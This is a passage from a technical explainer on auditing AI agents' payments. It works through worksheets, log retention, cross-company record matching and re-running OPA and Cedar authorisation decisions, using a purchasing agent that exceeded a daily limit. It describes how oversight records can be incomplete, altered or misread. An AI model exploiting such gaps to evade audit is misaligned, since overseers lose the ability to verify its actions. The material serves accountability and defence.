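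The result is slightly too strong if one reads "undecidable" as "nothing can be concluded". If the card payment had been €7,400, it would have broken the policy whether or not anyone approved it. When a policy requires every condition to hold, a verifier with a missing field cannot confirm compliance but may still find a violation from the remaining fields. Nian and colleagues get their stricter result by defining a decidable policy as one whose required fields all survive.

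They also leave out rules that depend on meaning, such as a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer. Even if a log contained an email's full text and recipient, two careful readers might disagree about whether the email broke that rule. Ana's firm avoids the problem because its policy consists of a list, an approval and two sums.

### A worksheet for Ana's agent

Suppose the firm tells its auditor, "Our purchasing agent was authorised to make its October payments." The overspending happened on 14 October 2026, and both payment companies have agreed to give the auditor their records. The completed worksheet below follows Zhao's format.

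| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "Our purchasing agent was authorised to make its October payments." |
| Policy and version | The firm's payment policy, version 3: listed supplier, a person's approval, at most €7,000 a payment and €10,000 a day through the two payment servers |
| Actions and period | Every payment the purchasing agent made through either server, 1–31 October 2026 |
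| Records and writers | Policy and dated supplier lists (the firm); harness log (the firm); payment logs (each payment company); approval logs (each company's authorisation server) |
| Decision rule | Each payment needs its own earlier approval for the same supplier and amount. The supplier must be on the list when the server accepts the payment. A payment that takes the day's total above €10,000 breaks the policy. Support also requires evidence that the records include every payment. |
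| Result | Contradicted: the payments on 14 October total €10,700 |
| Gaps | The card server should log the agent, the approval number and the policy version. Someone outside the firm should hold a dated copy of the policy. |
| Out of reach | What Ana understood when she approved; who must bear any loss |

The card company's log identifies the firm's account but not the agent, so it cannot show on its own that the purchasing agent made the €4,500 payment. The harness log, which the firm wrote, does link the payment to the agent. This entry is credible because, under Zhao's assumptions, a firm does not invent payments, and because it counts against the firm's own claim. The same log would be poor evidence that the agent made no other payments.

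Only the firm's own copy of the policy contains the daily limit, so the firm could raise the limit to €11,000 afterwards and present the altered policy as version 3. A copy given to the auditor on 1 October would prevent this.

Fixing the decision rule in advance can matter even when the records are poor. In the earlier example, two €4,500 card payments to one supplier had only one approval. The worksheet requires a separate approval for each payment, so if the card company's logs are complete, the claim is contradicted even though nobody can tell which payment lacked approval. If the firm could have decided later that one approval covered both payments, the claim might have passed on the same records.

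### Approvals and logging duties are not enough

A firm still needs the worksheet even if a person approves every action. Such approval is useful because a person may notice a strange payee, and a separate approval for each payment is easy to match with the logs. But Ana approved both payments on 14 October, and each approval was valid. Her phone showed one supplier and one amount at a time. Unless someone gives her the day's total from both companies, she cannot apply the daily limit, and asking her to confirm each payment again would not help.

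Frequent requests may also lead people to approve without reading. Zhao prefers a grant for a defined batch of actions, which a verifier can still check. Payment law allows something similar. The European Banking Authority (EBA), answering a question about batches, notes that the authentication must be specific to the total amount and the payees. That would be too loose for Ana's firm, because an agent could move €1,000 from one approved supplier to another without changing the total. A batch approval should therefore list the amount for each supplier.

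The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging, which makes it more likely that there are records to request. But Zhao argues that the Act does not specify which records settle a particular claim or who should write them. A firm could keep such logs for years and still lack the approval number that its own policy requires.

Technical standards leave the same work to the firm. Kasselman and colleagues want policies to be versioned and open to review, but they let each organisation decide what its policy says and what counts as compliance. This is sensible, because a limit that suits Ana's firm would make no sense for a hospital. Someone at the firm therefore has to write the claim down, preferably before the audit begins.

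## Collecting the records and joining them into one account

The auditor of Ana's firm now has a worksheet that lists the records needed and who writes each one. The auditor must next obtain those records while they still exist, then work out which entries in the different logs describe the same payment.

### Who has to keep logs, and who may see them

In 2026 the EU postponed Article 12 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to support automatic logging. According to Zhao, the requirement now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

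In the version adopted in 2024, Articles 19 and 26 require the provider of such a system and the organisation that uses it to each keep the logs under its own control for at least six months. Article 21 lets a public authority obtain the provider's logs if it gives its reasons, but these articles don't give that right to an auditor hired by a firm.

The Act would probably not help Ana's auditor much. Paying suppliers is not one of the uses in Annex III, and even if it were, the payment companies' logs would still be outside the firm's control. Six months can also be too short if approvals last 30 days. If the card company deleted entries after six months, an auditor asking on 1 April 2027 about a 14 October 2026 card payment would find the payment but not an approval that Ana gave on 20 September.

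Technical standards do not yet fill the gap. Zhao found in September 2026 that standards bodies were still drafting guidance on logging. Kasselman and colleagues require durable logs that reveal tampering, but leave the retention period to each organisation.

When an outside company runs the server, the firm therefore needs a contract that settles these matters in advance. For the purchasing agent, the contract with the card company should provide that:

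- each log entry includes the agent, the approval number and the policy version, which the card server currently leaves out
- the company keeps payments for as long as anyone can dispute them, and approvals for at least as long as the payments that relied on them
- the auditor can request records directly from the company, so that the firm has no chance to edit them on the way
- the company keeps old versions of the rules and supplier lists, and reports any log it loses

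A tool server could publish some of these terms in a form that software can read. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more secure extension of MCP in which a tool's description can specify what the server must log and for how long. The description of its sample tool, which returns sales figures, requires the server to log a summary of each call's parameters and result and keep it for at least 365 days. A harness could then refuse to use a tool with a shorter retention period. The firm would still want the contract, because a description does not oblige the company to pay for a missing log.

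### Matching names and clocks

Each party identifies the same agent differently. The harness might log "purchasing-agent", while the bank-transfer company has a client number and the card company has only the firm's account. OAuth tokens can help link these records. In the common format that Kasselman and colleagues describe, one field identifies the agent and another identifies the user it acts for. If the payment server logs both, the auditor can look up the client number in the authorisation server's registration records, which are better evidence than a list supplied by the firm.

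The auditor also needs to know when each name was in use, because a firm could retire one agent and give its client number to another. Kasselman and colleagues would prevent this confusion by giving every agent exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as that identity exists.

The token can also connect two logs. A server should not log the whole token, because anyone who reads the log might be able to use it, but it can log the token's identifier or hash. If the authorisation server issued the matching token to the purchasing agent, the auditor knows which grant was used for every call logged with that value. The token alone does not identify a single payment, because an agent can use it many times.

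Even when the names match, an auditor can get the order of events wrong if a server's clock is inaccurate. In Zhao's example of a compliant email, a person approved the grant at 10:02:11 and the mail gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. If the gateway's clock had been five seconds slow, it would have logged the delivery at 10:02:10, and the email would seem to have gone out before the approval.

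The auditor can estimate the difference between two clocks from any call that both sides logged. Suppose the harness sends a request at $t_0$ and receives the reply at $t_3$ by its own clock, while the server logs the request's arrival at $t_1$ and its reply at $t_2$. Let $\theta$ be the amount by which the server's clock is ahead. The request cannot arrive before the harness sends it, so $t_1 - \theta \ge t_0$. The reply cannot reach the harness before the server sends it, so $t_2 - \theta \le t_3$. Together these give

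$$t_2 - t_3 \le \theta \le t_1 - t_0.$$

For Ana's bank transfer, the harness might have logged 10:02:14 and 10:02:16, and the server 10:03:45 and 10:03:46. The server's clock would then be between 90 and 91 seconds ahead of the harness's. The firm controls the harness's clock, so a cautious auditor would also compare the payment server's clock with the bank's in the same way.

### Five payments that look the same

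After reconciling the names and clocks, the auditor can match calls to payments by supplier, amount and time. This works well for Ana's €6,200 transfer, but not for payments that look alike.

Suppose that five of the firm's agents use the card server with one shared key, and that each asks it to pay the same supplier €1,900 within a few minutes. The harness logs contain five calls and the card server's log contains five payments. The first call could belong to any of the five payments, the second to any of the remaining four, and so on, which gives

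$$5! = 5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 120$$

possible matchings. For $n$ calls and $n$ payments there are $n!$, so ten of each would give more than 3.6 million. Approvals make it worse. If Ana approved five payments with the same supplier and amount, and the card server did not log the approval numbers, each of the 120 matchings could go with 120 ways of assigning the approvals. That makes 14,400 possible accounts of the same few minutes.

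Other details reduce the number. If three of the payments had gone to one supplier and two to another, there would be only $3! \times 2! = 12$ ways to match them to the calls. Times can also rule out matchings. Say the agents made their calls at one-minute intervals from 10:00 to 10:04, and the server logged the payments at one-minute intervals from 10:01:30 to 10:05:30. If the server never takes more than three minutes to process a payment, each payment must belong to a call made 30, 90 or 150 seconds earlier, which leaves only eight of the 120 matchings.

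The auditor can rely on a verdict without knowing which call made which payment, provided the verdict is the same for every matching of payments to calls that fits the records. The five payments total €9,500 under any matching, so they comply with the €10,000 daily limit if the firm made no others that day. If one of the five callers was the travel agent, which had no permission to pay this supplier, then every matching contains one unauthorised payment and the auditor can report a violation. But any of the five payments could be the unauthorised one, so the firm would not know which to contest.

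All this assumes that neither log has lost an entry. The counting would be unnecessary if each call carried its own correlation identifier and the card server logged it, because only one matching would then be possible. The identifier would have to stay the same when the harness retries a call, which rules out MCP's request numbers.

### Records designed to be joined

Instead of leaving auditors to reconstruct these links, Kühlewind and Birkholz want the parties to create records that already fit together. The September 2026 version of their architecture has four types:

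| Record type | What it captures | Example from Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | Ana asks the agent to pay an invoice |
| Action | A call to another system, at the point where it took effect | The €6,200 transfer |
| Delegation | One party gives authority to another, within stated limits | Ana lets the agent request payments |
| Authorisation transition | A change in what the agent may do | Ana approves €6,200 for supplier S-114 |

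The parties link these records by passing an "audit context" with each call. It contains a trace identifier for the whole task, a parent identifier for the event that led to the current one, and the identities of who is acting and for whom. In Ana's case, the record of the transfer would link to the record of her request, which the bank-transfer company's log currently doesn't do. No central service has to match the records, but every party has to copy the identifiers correctly.

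A token could carry the audit context, or the harness could send it in a header with each call. If the authorisation server signs the token, the harness cannot change the identifiers in it, but the server must issue a new token whenever they change. Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample token includes the identifier of one interaction, so each new request from Ana would need its own token. The harness can write different headers for every call, but a faulty harness could attach a payment to the wrong request.

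It is less clear who writes the action record. In their overview, Kühlewind and Birkholz say the agent writes it and the outside service writes separate "service records". They later define the action record as a record from the boundary where the action took effect, which suggests that the service writes it. This matters to Ana's auditor, who would give more weight to the bank-transfer company's entry than to the harness's. The sample action record does not identify its writer, though the planned full format would at least distinguish whoever signs the record from the agent it describes.

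The parties then send their records to an audit store, which should be independent of the agent. Alternatively, each agent can run its own store and send copies to the agents it works with over their existing connections. This avoids a separate channel, but an auditor has to trust the agents' operators more. The parties can also use attestation, which gives evidence of which software was running, and in what configuration, when a party made the record. Another optional protection is a transparency log, which can show that the record existed by a certain time.

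### Who had permission, and when

A payment may pass through more than one agent. If the purchasing agent left the transfer to a second agent, the delegation chain would run from Ana to the purchasing agent, then to the second agent, then to the payment server. At each step, the auditor has to check that the party delegating authority had that authority and passed on no more than it had, and that the authority had not expired.

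Kühlewind and Birkholz's own samples show why it is worth putting the records side by side. Three of them have the same trace identifier:

| Time | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Action | An agent adds a calendar event, with permission to write to the calendar until 11:00 |
| 10:01 | Delegation | The agent lets a second agent send email until 10:30 |
| 10:02 | Authorisation transition | A user's approval extends the permission from reading the calendar to reading and writing |

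Each record looks fine by itself, but together they show an agent that wrote to the calendar two minutes before the user approved it. To clear the agent, an auditor would have to find an earlier permission that somebody withdrew between 10:00 and 10:02. The agent also let another agent send email, although its own recorded permission covered only the calendar. Kühlewind and Birkholz offer the samples only as illustrations, so the discrepancies are probably slips, but an auditor would have to follow up both if they appeared in real records.

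The auditor finds the permissions in force at a given moment by starting with the first grant and applying each recorded change in order. Suppose Ana let the agent read the bank balance from 1 October and make payments from 8 October. A payment on 5 October would have been unauthorised, but the auditor couldn't detect this from an authorisation server that stored only the agent's current permissions.

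The account needs to show both when a permission was withdrawn and when the server received notice, because the notice may arrive late. Kasselman and colleagues require a server to stop using a stored decision once it receives notice that the permission has ended, and to act on the notice "without undue delay". If Ana withdrew the agent's permission at 15:00 and the card server received the notice at 15:02, a payment at 15:01 would have lacked her permission even though the server had followed the rules. The firm and the card company would then have to use their contract to decide who bears the loss.

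Chains are most likely to break where they pass from one organisation to another. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that existing tokens were meant for a single organisation's systems and a few handovers. Kieran Sweeney, an engineer who commented on the auditing proposal, asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses a fixed key or a browser cookie instead of OAuth. The firm's document server is such a step because it uses a shared key.

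### Where the proposal stands

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May 2026 request to the IETF for a session to form a working group that would develop common record formats and ways to pass on the audit context. The IETF declined it on 6 July.

Kühlewind and Birkholz published their revised architecture two months later as an individual draft, which means no working group has adopted it. The draft lists six areas of further work, including the record formats, the headers and a way for auditors to search the records, and the field names in its samples are placeholders. Two payment companies that wanted to use the design today would have to agree on the details themselves.

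A finished version would still have limits. Kühlewind and Birkholz exclude services that refuse to keep records, operators who collude, the question of whether the model behind the agent has the right aims, and the use of the records to stop an action in progress.

### Which fields to record

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has progressed further. The IETF's working group on software identity adopted it, and the adopted version is known as AIMS. By Zhao's count, it has seven minimum audit fields, as did the July text. Each entry must record the agent, the user, the tool and the decision, along with any risk assessment that influenced the decision and any withdrawal of permission, with its cause.

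Hou and colleagues propose a longer entry for SMCP. The table compares their sample entry with the AIMS minimum and with Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample action record.

| Information | AIMS minimum | SMCP sample entry | Sample action record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delegation chain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correlation identifier | For a transaction or a request | For the session, the task and the whole chain of calls | For the whole task and the preceding event |
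| Arguments of the call | No | No | No |
| Decision | Yes | Yes, with any conditions | No |
| Policy | No | Name without version | No |
| Permission in force | No | No | Scope and expiry |
| Risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Withdrawal of permission | Yes | No | In a separate record |

The "or" in the AIMS minimum matters in practice. An identifier for a single request lets an auditor match the harness's entry for the €4,500 card payment with the card server's entry, which would solve the problem of the five equal payments, but it does not connect two payments in the same task. SMCP's identifier for the whole chain of calls does connect them, as does the trace identifier in Kühlewind and Birkholz's design.

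The two sample entries omit the call's arguments, as the AIMS minimum does. SMCP's description of the sample tool requires a summary of the parameters, but the sample log entry for that tool has no field for one. An auditor can guess from the result that somebody asked for North American sales in the third quarter of 2025, but after a payment the result might only be "success". The auditor would then have to find the server's reply through its audit reference and use the call's number in that reply to find the original request, provided somebody had kept both messages.

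SMCP would make names easier to match, because a registry gives every user, agent and server a 32-character identity code. But the firm and both payment companies would have to register. Hou and colleagues also support their design with constructed examples rather than results from a working deployment.

For the card payment, Ana's firm could ask the card company for something simpler:

```json
{
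  "time": "2026-10-14T14:20:07Z",
  "trace": "t-5c19",
  "call": "c-02",
  "agent": "purchasing-agent",
  "on_behalf_of": "ana",
  "approval": "A-0882",
  "policy": "card-payments-v3",
  "supplier_list": "2026-10-12",
  "supplier": "S-131",
  "amount_eur": 4500,
  "decision": "allow"
}
```

The auditor can use the approval number to find Ana's approval in the authorisation server's log, and the call identifier to find the harness's entry. They can use the policy version and the date of the supplier list to look up the rule that the server applied.

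### What a shared identifier gives away

The `trace` field creates a privacy risk. If the bank-transfer company and the card company both log "t-5c19", they can compare their logs and see that the two payments belonged to one task. With enough shared identifiers, they could piece together what the firm buys and when.

Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the rest of the audit context could also show an outside service roughly how large a task is, who took part in it earlier and how its steps fit together. They note that operators of ordinary tracing systems already use such data to profile accounts, and that attackers use it for reconnaissance. In Ana's case, the delegation chain would also give each payment company her name or pseudonym, even if the company had no need to know which employee started the task.

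One remedy is to give each company a different identifier for the same task. The harness could compute the identifier for server $s$ from the trace identifier and a secret key $k$:

$$p_s = \mathrm{HMAC}(k,\ \text{trace} \,\|\, s)$$

HMAC is a standard function that works like a hash but needs a key. The two companies would see values that look unrelated, while an auditor with the key could recompute both from the harness's log. The firm should give the auditor the key in advance, because a firm that kept the only copy could destroy or withhold it when an audit began.

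Kühlewind and Birkholz also suggest encrypting the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. The encryption has to produce a different result each time, or both companies would receive the same encrypted value and could use it to link the payments. For the delegation chain, they suggest that the firm replace the names with opaque codes before a call leaves its systems, and keep a list of what each code means. This protects Ana's privacy well, but it makes the auditor depend on a list held by the firm being audited. Giving the auditor a dated copy would again reduce the risk.

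Hashes can keep the content of a record private while still letting an auditor check it later. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend them for conversations and the results of tool calls. They work less well for payments, which have few possible values. With 500 suppliers and amounts up to €7,000, to the cent, there are only 350 million combinations, and an ordinary computer could hash them all in minutes to find the one that matches. To prevent this, the firm would have to add a long random value to each payment before hashing it, and give that value only to the auditor.

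Many checks, including the one for the daily limit, do not need a shared identifier. The approval rule requires a link between the card server and the card company's own authorisation server, but an approval number that never leaves the company is enough. The auditor needs an identifier that crosses company boundaries mainly to tell which of Ana's requests led to which payment. With a separate identifier for each company, the auditor can do this without letting the two companies link their records.

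## Re-running a single authorisation decision

Even after matching a payment with its approval and log entries, the auditor has only the payment company's claim that the rule allowed it. The auditor can test this claim by re-evaluation, which means giving a policy engine the same rule and facts, then comparing the new result with the logged one. Re-evaluation moves no money and does not involve the agent's model, so it is easy to repeat, but it works only if somebody kept everything the decision depended on.

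### What goes into a decision

On 4 November 2026, Ana's agent asks the bank-transfer server to pay €6,000 to supplier S-127. Ana approves the payment on her phone, and at 10:02 the company's policy engine returns *allow*. The decision $d$ depends on six inputs:

$$d = E_v(P,\ q,\ D,\ t,\ X)$$

| Input | In this payment | If the auditor lacks the original |
|---|---|---|
| $P$: policy text and version | Version 3: listed supplier, a person's approval, at most €7,000 | Without the text there is nothing to run, and another version may reverse the result |
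| $v$: version of the engine $E$ | The release that the company had installed | Another release may read the rule differently or contain a corrected bug |
| $q$: request with its arguments | Pay S-127 €6,000 | Nobody can test the amount or the supplier |
| $D$: data about people and resources | The supplier list and Ana's approval | The current list may differ from the one at 10:02 |
| $t$: time | 10:02, with an approval that expires at 10:15 | A re-run in the afternoon treats the approval as expired |
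| $X$: outside lookups | None, though a company might request a fraud score from another service | The service may return a different score the next time |

A missing input is usually easy to notice, because the engine stops with an error or the auditor sees the gap. An input that somebody has updated since the original decision is more dangerous, because the engine runs normally and returns a clear result based on the new value instead of the one used at the time.

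As with a missing log field, the auditor may still be able to show a violation when an input is lost. But the result for the €6,000 payment depends on whether S-127 was on the list, so the decision is undecidable if nobody kept the list.

The engine version is easy to overlook. Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine, has two versions of its policy language, Rego. According to Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, a policy package can specify which version it uses. If it doesn't, OPA uses the current version unless the operator started OPA with a flag for the old one. The auditor may therefore need the engine's start-up settings as well as its version number.

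### Four re-runs of one payment

At 11:30 that day, the firm removes S-127 from its supplier list. At noon, version 4 of the policy lowers the limit for a single payment to €5,000. That evening the auditor re-runs the 10:02 decision with each combination of policy and list, setting the clock to 10:02 every time.

| | Supplier list at 10:02 | Supplier list after 11:30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 3 (at most €7,000)** | Allow | Deny: supplier not listed |
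| **Version 4 (at most €5,000)** | Deny: over the limit | Deny: over the limit and supplier not listed |

Only the old policy with the old list gives the original result. An auditor who used the current policy and list would wrongly conclude that the company had let through a forbidden payment. An auditor who restored the old policy but not the old list would reach the same wrong conclusion. This second mistake is probably more likely, since firms often keep every version of a policy text but overwrite rows in a supplier database.

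A re-run with the new list can also hide a violation. If S-127 had been missing from the list at 10:02 and the firm had added it at 11:30, the re-run would return *allow*.

The other combinations are useful for planning. Before introducing version 4, the firm could run it against October's payments to see which ones it would have stopped. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) recommends such a comparison before any policy change, so that staff see which decisions would change as well as the edited text. The firm should label the results as hypothetical, because a payment that version 4 would have stopped did not break version 3.

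The auditor also has to know when the payment must satisfy the rule. If the company accepted the payment at 10:02 but sent the order to the bank at 12:15, the decision was correct when the engine made it but out of date when the money moved. The company's worksheet requires the supplier to be on the supplier list when the server accepts the payment. Other organisations may want a second check before the order goes to the bank.

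*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that can approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before payment a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The paper's system checks immediately before payment whether the approval is still current, and in this case it sends the claim to a senior reviewer. Restoring the old estimate would not make the approval valid again, because the change remains in the log.

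In a scripted test of 42 cases, the system found 15 approvals that later changes had invalidated. It held back 14 actions and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The test compared it only with a system designed never to recheck a decision, so the result shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not that it works better than other ways of checking just before payment. An auditor would have two decisions to re-run, the original approval and the check just before payment.

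### What an Open Policy Agent log preserves

If the bank-transfer company uses OPA, its log entry for the payment might look like this:

```json
{
  "labels": { "id": "bank-engine-1", "version": "v1.19.0" },
  "decision_id": "d-7f20",
  "bundles": {
    "payments": { "revision": "policy-v3-list-1102" }
  },
  "path": "payments/allow",
  "input": {
    "agent": "purchasing-agent",
    "supplier": "S-127",
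    "amount_eur": 6000,
    "person_approved": true,
    "approval_expires": "2026-11-04T10:15:00Z",
    "payer_account": "**REDACTED**"
  },
  "masked": ["/input/payer_account"],
  "erased": ["/input/access_token"],
  "nd_builtin_cache": {
    "time.now_ns": { "[]": 1793786520000000000 }
  },
  "result": true,
  "requested_by": "10.0.4.17:53122",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-04T10:02:00Z"
}
```

Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* defines the fields, and most of them correspond to one of the six inputs.

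| Field | What it contains | Use in a re-run |
|---|---|---|
| `labels` | The copy of OPA that decided, and its version | Choosing the engine |
| `bundles`, `revision` | A label for the package of policy and data | Finding the policy and often the supplier list |
| `path` | The rule that the server asked about | Asking the same question |
| `input` | The request and any facts sent with it | Supplying the arguments |
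| `nd_builtin_cache` | Stored results of functions that can return something different each time | Supplying the time and outside lookups |
| `masked`, `erased` | The places where the operator replaced or removed a value | Spotting damaged inputs |
| `result` | The decision | Comparing with the new result |
| `requested_by` | Usually the network address of the caller | None, and it does not identify the agent |

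The company can also give each rule an identifier. OPA then lists the rules that it evaluated successfully, which helps an auditor see why a re-run produced a different decision.

The `revision` field refers to a bundle, a compressed archive of policy and data files that OPA downloads while running. The field is optional and can contain any text, such as the identifier of a saved version of the code. The text is only a label, so the company has to keep every bundle it has used and ensure that nobody reuses a label for different contents.

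If the company signed the bundle, the auditor can check that the archived copy matches the signed one, because the signature covers a hash of each file. The signature does not prove when the company used the bundle, since OPA treats the signature's date as information only. An auditor might well use `opa eval` for the re-run, but that command does not check bundle signatures, so the auditor has to verify them separately.

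An operator can load some data directly instead of through a bundle, which is convenient for a supplier list that changes several times a day. The log has no field for the version of such data, so two entries with the same revision could depend on different lists. The payment server can fix this by sending the list's date in `input`, along with whether the supplier was on it.

The revision is still better evidence of what the engine applied than the firm's announcement that version 4 took effect at noon. In the documentation's sample configuration, OPA checks for new bundles every 10 to 20 seconds, so a payment at 12:00:05 could still pass under version 3. If a new bundle fails its signature check, OPA keeps the old one. If OPA restarts without a connection, it can load a saved copy from disk.

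Masking protects passwords and personal data, and `masked` and `erased` show where the operator applied it. Its effect on a re-run depends on the field. Removing the access token does not affect the firm's rule, but replacing the amount with "REDACTED" would give the €7,000 test text instead of a number. A company can avoid this by masking only fields that no rule reads, or by giving the auditor a sealed copy of the originals.

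The cache of function results can also be missing, because OPA removes it and retries the upload when a log entry is too large. The documentation mentions no marker for the omission, so an auditor has to read the policy to see whether it uses functions whose results are cached. Replies fetched from web services can be very large, so the decisions that depend most on outside information are the most likely to lose their cache. An operator can also configure OPA to drop whole entries, either by rule or above a set number per second.

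### The same decision in Cedar

Cedar makes the role of the data easier to see. The rule for the €7,000 limit, as written earlier in Cedar, permits a payment if the supplier belongs to the group `SupplierList::"approved"`. The rule does not name S-127. That information is in the entity store, a collection of records about people and things that the engine receives with each request:

```json
[
  {
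    "uid": { "type": "Supplier", "id": "S-127" },
    "attrs": {},
    "parents": [{ "type": "SupplierList", "id": "approved" }]
  }
]
```

The engine works through the 10:02 request roughly as follows:

1. It checks that the purchasing agent is asking to pay.
2. It looks up S-127 and finds the approved list among its parents.
3. It checks that a person has approved and that 6,000 is no more than 7,000.
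4. One "permit" policy now matches and no "forbid" policy does, so it returns *allow*.

After 11:30 the list of parents is empty, so the second step fails and the engine returns *deny*, even though the policy and the request have not changed.

A missing fact can also turn a denial into an approval. When a Cedar policy refers to a value that isn't there, the engine ignores that policy, as Disselkoen and colleagues explain. With the rule above this is safe, because ignoring the only "permit" leads to *deny*. But the company might have written a broad "permit" for all approved payments and put the limit in a separate policy:

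```
forbid(principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount_eur > 7000 };
```

If the log no longer contains the amount, a re-run ignores this policy and allows a payment of €62,000. Cedar's validator prevents such errors as long as every request has the expected fields. An auditor should therefore check that a reconstructed request has those fields before trusting the result.

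There is also unusually good evidence that Cedar's engine applies rules correctly. Disselkoen and colleagues wrote a short, readable model of the engine in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They proved, for example, that the order of the policies never affects the decision. They then ran the model and the production code on millions of random inputs and compared the results.

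These comparisons and related tests found 21 bugs, six of them in the comparison between the production authoriser and its model. One bug was in an outside package for reading network addresses, and the package was later replaced. An auditor who re-runs an old decision on a newer release might get a different result because of such a fix, even though the rule hasn't changed. Running the Lean model as well would check the result against separately written code.

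A related tool can prove that two sets of Cedar policies allow exactly the same requests, whatever the data. If the company had tidied up the wording of version 3 in October, the auditor could use this tool to confirm that the edit didn't change which requests were allowed, instead of re-running the decision for every payment.

### Designs that preserve the inputs

Several recent designs have had re-evaluation as a goal from the start. Bhadane and colleagues take the most direct approach. For every decision, their system stores a "decision read set" containing the value and version of each fact or rule the engine used. An auditor can then rebuild the decision from the log without querying a model or an outside service again. Storing the values makes the log larger and more sensitive, but auditors have less to look for later.

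*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) stores much less. It converts each request to a standard form, the action $A$, so that requests with the same meaning produce the same hash even if their fields are in a different order. It computes the decision from $A$, the policy $P$ and the system state $S$. The record contains hashes of $A$ and $S$, a policy version, the result, the time and a link to the previous record.

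Replaying a decision requires data beyond the record, because nobody can recover a supplier list from its hash. Fatmi claims that the record is enough, but the paper's own definition of the record has the auditor look up the original action, policy and state first. The hashes let the auditor check that the originals someone produces are the right ones. But the sample record identifies the policy only by a name, "policies:v12", so the auditor has to trust that nobody has edited version 12.

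Converting requests to a standard form carries a small risk of removing something important. In Fatmi's example, the conversion harmlessly removes a trailing space and an empty field from an email, but a careless conversion could remove something from a payment request that the bank acts on. The auditor should therefore ask for the original request too.

VeriWeave, the system of Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, identifies the policy by a hash instead of a name. It also treats the time and the sources available at that time as inputs. This matters because a law published in August 2026 may apply only from December 2027, and a re-run should not enforce it early. In a test on invented cases, switching off replay under the historical policy lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 91.6% and made the system wrongly allow 6.7% of all cases.

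VeriWeave can return *review* as well as *allow* or *deny*. It uses a small statistical model to score documents such as change approvals, and accepts those above a threshold. The auditor therefore also needs the scoring model and threshold that were in use when the decision was made. If the log contained only the policy hash and the document, re-running the decision could give a different result after the company had retrained the model.

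In these three designs, the auditor still has to find out where the facts came from. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that independent services sign the facts. Before a risky action, the agent receives an identifier for that action and collects a signed statement about each condition. Each statement contains the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse a statement from another action. A central service checks the signatures and evaluates a Cedar policy.

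Salfeld-Nebgen's main example is an agent that wants to release new software. The policy requires these conditions:

- the tests have passed and cover at least 80% of the code
- at least two reviewers have approved, and no comments remain unresolved
- a security scan has found no critical or high-risk weaknesses

The testing service signs the first statement, the code-review service signs the second and the scanner signs the third. The log keeps the signed statements, so an auditor can check every signature and then re-evaluate the policy. For Ana's payment, the firm's supplier register could sign "S-127 is listed" and the authorisation server could sign her approval.

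| Design | What it keeps of the policy | What it keeps of the request and facts | What the auditor still has to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPA log | Bundle revision, if there is one | Request, except masked values, and results of changeable functions | The bundle and any data loaded separately |
| Bhadane and colleagues | Values and versions of the rules used | Every value used, with its version | The engine |
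| Faramesh | Version name | Hashes | The original request, state and policy |
| VeriWeave | Hash | Assessments of the evidence, with reasons | The policy, scoring model and threshold |
| Salfeld-Nebgen | No version in the listed log fields | Signed statements | The policy in force and the signers' public keys |

The comparison is based on papers and prototypes, so it shows what the designers intended to keep. None of the papers reports an outside auditor re-running decisions from a payment company's live system.

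### Re-deriving a choice from recorded verdicts

*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) reports what looks like a stronger result. The system it describes receives a goal, evaluates several ways to achieve it, removes those that break a policy and picks the highest-scoring one left. It saves a record of the options, verdicts and scores. Chernov tested whether six questions an auditor might ask could be answered from a record alone, and compared Brain API's records with the logs of an ordinary system that accepts or rejects one proposal at a time. On average, Brain API's records contained the answers to 6.0 of the six questions and the ordinary logs contained the answers to 2.0.

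Much of this gap comes from the choice of questions, as Chernov acknowledges. Two are about alternatives and another is about which option the system chose, but the ordinary system had no alternatives to record.

The last question is whether somebody can re-derive the decision from the record. Chernov managed it for 10 of 10 decisions and concludes that an auditor can verify one "without the engine, the policies, or the original inputs". The procedure takes the options that the record marks as having passed and picks the one with the highest score:

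$$c^* = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{c\,:\,\text{verdict}(c)\,=\,\text{pass}} \text{score}(c)$$

This formula tests whether the system picked the best of the options marked "pass". It includes neither the policy nor the facts, so it can't test whether those marks are correct. If a faulty engine had marked a payment to an unlisted supplier "pass", the record would contain that verdict and the re-derivation would succeed. Checking the authorisation would mean evaluating the policy again to see whether "pass" was the correct verdict.

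Brain API's records would only partly support re-running a decision. The real record that Chernov diagrams contains no snapshot of the context and refers to the user's goal only by an identifier. The policy version appears inside the explanation of why one option failed. But the record contains the chosen object in full, so an auditor who obtained the right policy elsewhere could probably re-run some decisions.

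Another of Chernov's tests gives better evidence about the policy engine. It used published policies for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, with sample objects and the correct verdict for each. Brain API's rule language could express 28 of the 49 policies, and the prototype matched the published verdict in all 42 cases tested. An earlier run matched only 37 because the rule language couldn't handle exemptions properly.

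A further test on Cedar's example policies found three defects in the model. One was an assumption that anything not forbidden is allowed, which would have inverted every authorisation policy. Re-deriving choices from recorded verdicts could not have revealed this defect.

### When a language model applies the rule

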